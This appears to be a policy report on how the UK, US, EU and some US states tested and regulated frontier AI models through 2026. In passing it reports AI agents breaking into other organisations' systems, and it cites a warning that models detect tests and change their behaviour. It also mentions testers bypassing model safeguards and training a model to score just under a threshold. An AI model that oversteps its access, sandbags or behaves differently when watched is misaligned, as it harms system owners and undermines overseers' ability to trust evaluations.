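The warning time is also short because open-weight models may soon match closed ones. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to finish the simulated network attack, though Kimi K3 finished it only once in ten attempts. In the AI Security Institute's internal tests of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. Its 2026 tests found narrower gaps, but the institute warned that these gaps did not predict how soon open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Advance access to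 a closed model thus gives a government some idea of what anyone may be able to download within months.

### What developers did with the findings

The tests' best-documented effect has come through feedback to developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards, before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic said the findings helped it strengthen those filters. No law required the company to take part or to fix anything.

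In July 2026 Transformer found that the reports Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, and the one OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by the American one. It saw this as a sign that the UK institute was better at finding faults that other agencies missed.

The difference in staff and money makes that plausible, but the evidence is weak. Developers write these reports and choose whom to credit. The US institute can test in classified settings, and a developer could not publish findings from those tests. Anthropic's earlier account credited both institutes, so American testers had been finding useful faults not long before. The comparison reflects the institutes' visible contributions better than their skill.

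Developers also gain from this kind of feedback. A government team with access to weapons experts and intelligence specialists can find faults that a company would struggle to find alone, and it does not charge for the work. This helps explain why companies that had kept the UK institute waiting in early 2024 later gave both institutes early versions of their models. It also suggests that companies would cooperate less reliably if a test might stop them from releasing a model.

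### The halt in American publication

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the US institute to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites an earlier report based on several people familiar with the matter, and Transformer later reported the same. The government, rather than the developers, stopped publication, a month after announcing agreements that it said would serve the public interest.

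Despite the halt, NIST posted the Kimi K3 results on its website in July. The assessment, conducted jointly with Britain, covered a Chinese model that had done worse than its American rivals. This exception fitted the institute's official aims, which included competition with China. Scale AI, the institute's partner, published its chemistry benchmark itself in October.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how testers broke through a safeguard would help others do the same, and the UK institute withheld its own biology findings in 2024. But overall scores reveal much less than methods do, and the institute kept publishing scores for Mythos Preview. Halting all publication also withholds reassuring results and leaves the public to rely on whatever developers choose to disclose.

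According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the institute was still not publishing its research. Legislators were considering the institute's budget and legal status at the time, and without the reports they lacked the best public evidence of what it was achieving.

### Influence over releases

Neither institute appears to have caused a developer to cancel a release. In 2024 both bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and told Anthropic before the launch. Other companies' models had similar faults. The decision to release was Anthropic's alone, and it went ahead, though it may have made changes first.

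In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the US institute had only a minor part in these decisions. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the Anthropic model's technical abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer attributed the outcome mainly to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Wiles and Bessent who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the models.

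This account comes from journalists, and a technical briefing can influence a decision without leaving a public record. If the account is right, the government had skilled testers, access to the model and the power to restrict it, but made little use of the testers. A legal right of access would not have changed that, because the institute had already tested the model. No rule required officials to consider its findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released the text by September. The institute was expected to have a "crucial" role in the framework.

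The UK institute has no power over releases either, but Transformer judged it more influential within its own government. Its work informs regulators, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state body that advises British organisations on computer security. The Mythos Preview report ended with advice to install updates, control access to systems and keep good logs. So Britain could use a test to help potential victims prepare, whatever Anthropic decided about the model.

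Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability under which an overseer must be able to observe conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Under the voluntary agreements, the institutes can observe a model only when its developer lets them. They can discuss what they find, but they cannot insist on an answer or penalise a bad one. Rost also warns that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that even full access to the weights does not solve this.

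Skilled testers gained influence without a right of access, mostly over safeguards and advice to defenders. Developers found their skill useful and in return gave them earlier and less restricted models. A right of access would have mattered most in early 2024, when the UK institute had the staff but three of the four leading developers had not let it test a model before release. It could also have given the institute more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

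## Which legal powers governments had gained by the end of 2026

By December 2026 the European Union had the legal power to make a developer open a closed model to outside evaluation, which the British and American testing institutes lacked. The US government had used export law, rather than a law about AI, to force Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Most of what the federal government asked of developers was still voluntary, but a few US states had begun to pass binding rules.

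| What a government can demand | Binding in December 2026 | Binding later, or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| A document | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 |
| An incident report | EU AI Act; SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| An outside audit | No general duty on frontier developers | SB 315, from 2028; the White House accord, voluntary |
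| Access to a model | EU AI Act | Trump's June 2026 order, voluntary |
| A halt to release or use | EU AI Act; US export controls | None |

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up the federal government's main process for testing frontier models, but developers do not have to take part. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to build the process: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

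The departments first develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities. They must consult NIST, but the order does not mention the US institute. The law firm Ropes & Gray called this a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian one, in charge of evaluating commercial products.

The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. Ropes & Gray pointed out that the developer may find the answer hard to predict because the criteria are secret. Outsiders also can't comment on the criteria, although they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

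If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. But a developer could offer only three days and still be taking part, because 30 is a maximum.

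The 30 days also end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure. If a developer gave them another month to repair their systems, the government would first see the model two months before ordinary customers. Officials and the developer choose the partners together, and Ropes & Gray warned that this could create a tier of companies with privileged access to the best models.

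The order ends this section with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The disclaimer stops officials from citing the section as authority for requiring a licence, but it doesn't forbid such a requirement under another law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. A developer also could not sue over a breach of the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

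The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. In July the Congressional Research Service said further gaps could appear if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

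The order also provided no new money. It required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, but the department had not specifically requested funds for one in its 2027 budget. Congress could therefore limit the order's effect by withholding funds, without voting on AI policy.

### The unpublished framework

The departments had to design the voluntary framework by 1 August. The White House reviewed a finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to a blog post by Goryachev (2026), *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. The companies that would use the framework had therefore seen it, but the public had not.

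On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. They said they appreciated the administration's efforts but objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access. Five weeks later the framework was still secret. Conner listed basic questions this left open, such as which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

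Britain's institute has the best-staffed testing team, but it relies on American developers for early access to closed models. If the voluntary American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, the institute could lose some of its technical capacity. Otherwise, it could continue the joint tests it began with its American counterpart in 2024.

A developer could train a model to stay just below a known score, which is a reason to keep the test questions and the threshold secret. The government could still publish the procedure, including how long a review lasts, who takes part and what happens after a bad result, without revealing how to pass.

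### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump published a further set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The same day he signed a legally separate executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

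The accord's main steps concern how companies supervise themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that each company would set up "robust internal controls" and hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they worked. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

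The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This promise followed the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. It is easier to check than most of the 2023 pledges, because the owner of a hacked system may notice and complain. But a break-in alone would not prove that a company had broken its promise, because the companies promised only to work to prevent break-ins.

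The table compares the accord with the White House commitments of July 2023, which the law firm Crowell grouped under safety, security and public trust.

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, later 16 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
| Main subject | Eight areas, from red-teaming to cancer research | Control of the companies' own models |
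| Outside check | Some testing by independent experts, but no auditor | An external auditor hired by each company |
| Responsibility inside the company | No named body | A committee of the board |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, agreed afterwards |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments mainly by specifying who does the checking. It also includes Elon Musk's AI business, which never signed the earlier text, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which did. The steps that Rugaber and colleagues described don't cover watermarks or research on societal risks, both of which were in the 2023 commitments.

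Trump had talked of a committee of about 10 people to oversee the whole effort, and in early October he named four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. One of his deputies, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress as head of the Federal Trade Commission that the agency had no authority to regulate AI.

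The task force agreed dates with all six companies on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

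Under this timetable, the auditors start up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against are in place. Each company sets its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met a very low one. The auditors also have no deadline, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so the first board reviews may take place without any audit results.

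Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators working inside the company, so they probably have less to do to meet the December deadline than the other four companies. But an evaluator who studies whether a model deceives its users is not necessarily doing an auditor's job. An auditor would have to find out whether the company's controls work day to day, including in cases the company would rather not show.

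Experts at the University of Southern California disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, because the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

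### Export controls and the delay of GPT-5.6

The Trump administration had already used compulsion before it collected these signatures. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The government did this by imposing export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

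Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can add a whole category to a public list, or it can act much faster by notifying a single company that one of its products now needs a licence. In some cases, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export.

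These rules are hard to comply with for a company that offers a model over the internet, because its customers live in many countries and some of its customers and staff in the United States are foreign citizens. If the company cannot quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it may have to switch the model off for everyone. This would explain how an export rule could take a model offline within the United States. Export law was written mainly for things that cross a border, so a court might not accept every use of it against an online service.

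Export law is also a poor tool for making a model safer. The government can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, but the law sets no standard for safeguards or testing. A company could comply by offering the model only to Americans, some of whom might still use it for hacking. The government would gain time, but export law alone wouldn't ensure that anyone used that time to make the model safer.

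The delay of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service mentioned Anthropic's suspension as a separate approach from the voluntary order but did not mention OpenAI's model. If OpenAI waited because officials asked it to, the government did not need any legal power to get the delay. It had already shown with Anthropic what it could do to a company that went ahead, so OpenAI would have had some reason to agree.

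According to Transformer, American evaluators had little say in either case, but officials could read Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the British institute's report on it. A government can therefore compel a developer using only the developer's own warnings and another country's tests, but it would struggle to tell from that evidence when the model was safe enough to return.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

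Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system. The best argument for this label is the combined effect of the order and the export controls. Under the order, officials receive a model before release and compare it with a secret threshold, and they can use the export controls to take it offline. A developer that declined to take part could still have its model taken offline, and might have less support in government if that happened.

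Defenders of the administration can argue from the order's text that it does not create a licensing system. Developers choose whether to submit a model, the government gets at most 30 days, and no one needs permission to release a model afterward. Under a licensing system, the law would require developers to apply. The Congressional Research Service took a similar view, describing the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance.

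Ropes & Gray expected the position to change over time, because a voluntary framework that most of the industry joins can become a standard of care, and companies outside it may face informal pressure. The firm compared the framework with California's certification scheme for companies selling AI to the state, since rules adopted for one purpose can shape what the wider market expects.

The federal government is also a large customer. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security that calls for reliable and controllable systems. ML Strategies, a government relations firm, noted that the memorandum includes provisions on vendor control and contract accountability. A developer that wants defence work may therefore have to accept contract terms that no statute requires. Those terms do not bind companies that choose not to sell to the government.

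Companies can lawfully refuse what the order asks without penalty, so the order on its own is not a licensing system. The government's treatment of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 came much closer to one, but it lacked the published criteria, known decision times and right of appeal that usually make licensing predictable. The process depended heavily on the president's advisers.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

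State legislatures went further than Congress in imposing duties specifically on frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. This made the central promise of the Seoul commitments law in California, though companies still set their own risk thresholds.

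Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation by a large developer.

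New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois enacted the similar SB 315 in July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company that refuses an audit will be breaking the law, whereas the audits under the White House accord are not required by statute.

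None of the three laws gives state officials a general right to test a model or approve its release. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. California's law may still be effective, because a public finding that a company broke its own safety framework could harm the company more than the fine.

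The state laws may not last. An executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, according to Ropes & Gray, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard. Overriding a state law would still take an act of Congress or a court ruling, because an executive order cannot repeal one.

The stalled Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI development for three years. ML Strategies reported that it would also introduce transparency duties and outside audits. The Congressional Research Service noted that another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. If Congress blocked the state laws before creating equivalent federal duties, the United States would lose its only binding rules written specifically for frontier developers.

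### The European Union's enforcement powers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after those duties began. It enforces them through its AI Office. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, falls under the stricter duties for the most powerful models.

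The AI Office can enforce the rules in stages, first requesting documents such as the results of the developer's own tests. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A warning from the EU's scientific panel can also prompt an investigation.

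The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers that refuse requests for documents or access, or that breach their main duties. American and British testers lack this full set of powers. However, the powers apply only to models placed on the EU market, so a company could avoid them by launching elsewhere first.

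The office's safety unit had more than 40 staff in 2026, so it could study a few models closely but not every release. The office may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This increases the number of evaluators, but many of the available specialists have ties to developers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the Commission has used these powers, because it can request documents without announcing it. It does not appear to have fined a developer of general-purpose models in the first four months. That is little indication of its willingness to do so, because it must first gather evidence and hear the company's defence. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

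The power may be useful even before anyone uses it, because a developer that knows the AI Office can demand its test results has a reason to run the tests and keep proper records. In early 2024 the British institute had to wait for companies to agree, while the AI Office can threaten a fine of 3% of turnover when it negotiates.

### Britain without a frontier AI law

Britain had no comparable law at the end of 2026. Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government's first legislative programme mentioned these rules. The government does not appear to have introduced a bill on frontier models since. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but such bills seldom pass without government support.

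The British institute therefore still tests closed models by agreement. By 2026 it could have told Parliament in detail what access a tester needs, so a shortage of evaluators is a poor explanation for the delay in legislating. One possible reason is that the agreements work tolerably well, and ministers may fear that a compulsory scheme would make developers less willing to share anything beyond what the law required.

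### Which powers need evaluators

A government without evaluators can demand a document and check that it exists. California's attorney general could also compare a company's published safety framework with a whistleblower's account of what happened. But judging whether the company's tests were hard enough requires an evaluator.

An emergency office can receive an incident report, ask what happened and warn other agencies. But companies can report only the incidents they notice, and a regulator without technical staff cannot tell whether a company that reports no incidents has safe models or poor monitoring.

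Audits move most of the technical work to the auditor, so Illinois could require them without having its own laboratory. Someone still has to decide what a competent audit includes. Financial auditors check companies against accounting standards that those companies did not write, and no equivalent exists for frontier AI. A small expert team could write such a standard for the whole industry, with far fewer people than it would take to audit every developer.

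The power to access a model depends on evaluators more than any of the other powers do. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but its own staff have to decide what to ask, specify the access needed and recognise an evasive answer. The NSA needs the same skills to set its threshold under the June order.

The power to order a halt is the easiest to use without evaluators and to misuse. The Commerce Department could restrict Mythos and Fable if political officials decided to. To lift a restriction based on evidence that the problem had been fixed, a government would have to tell the developer which ability or missing safeguard was the problem, then retest the model.
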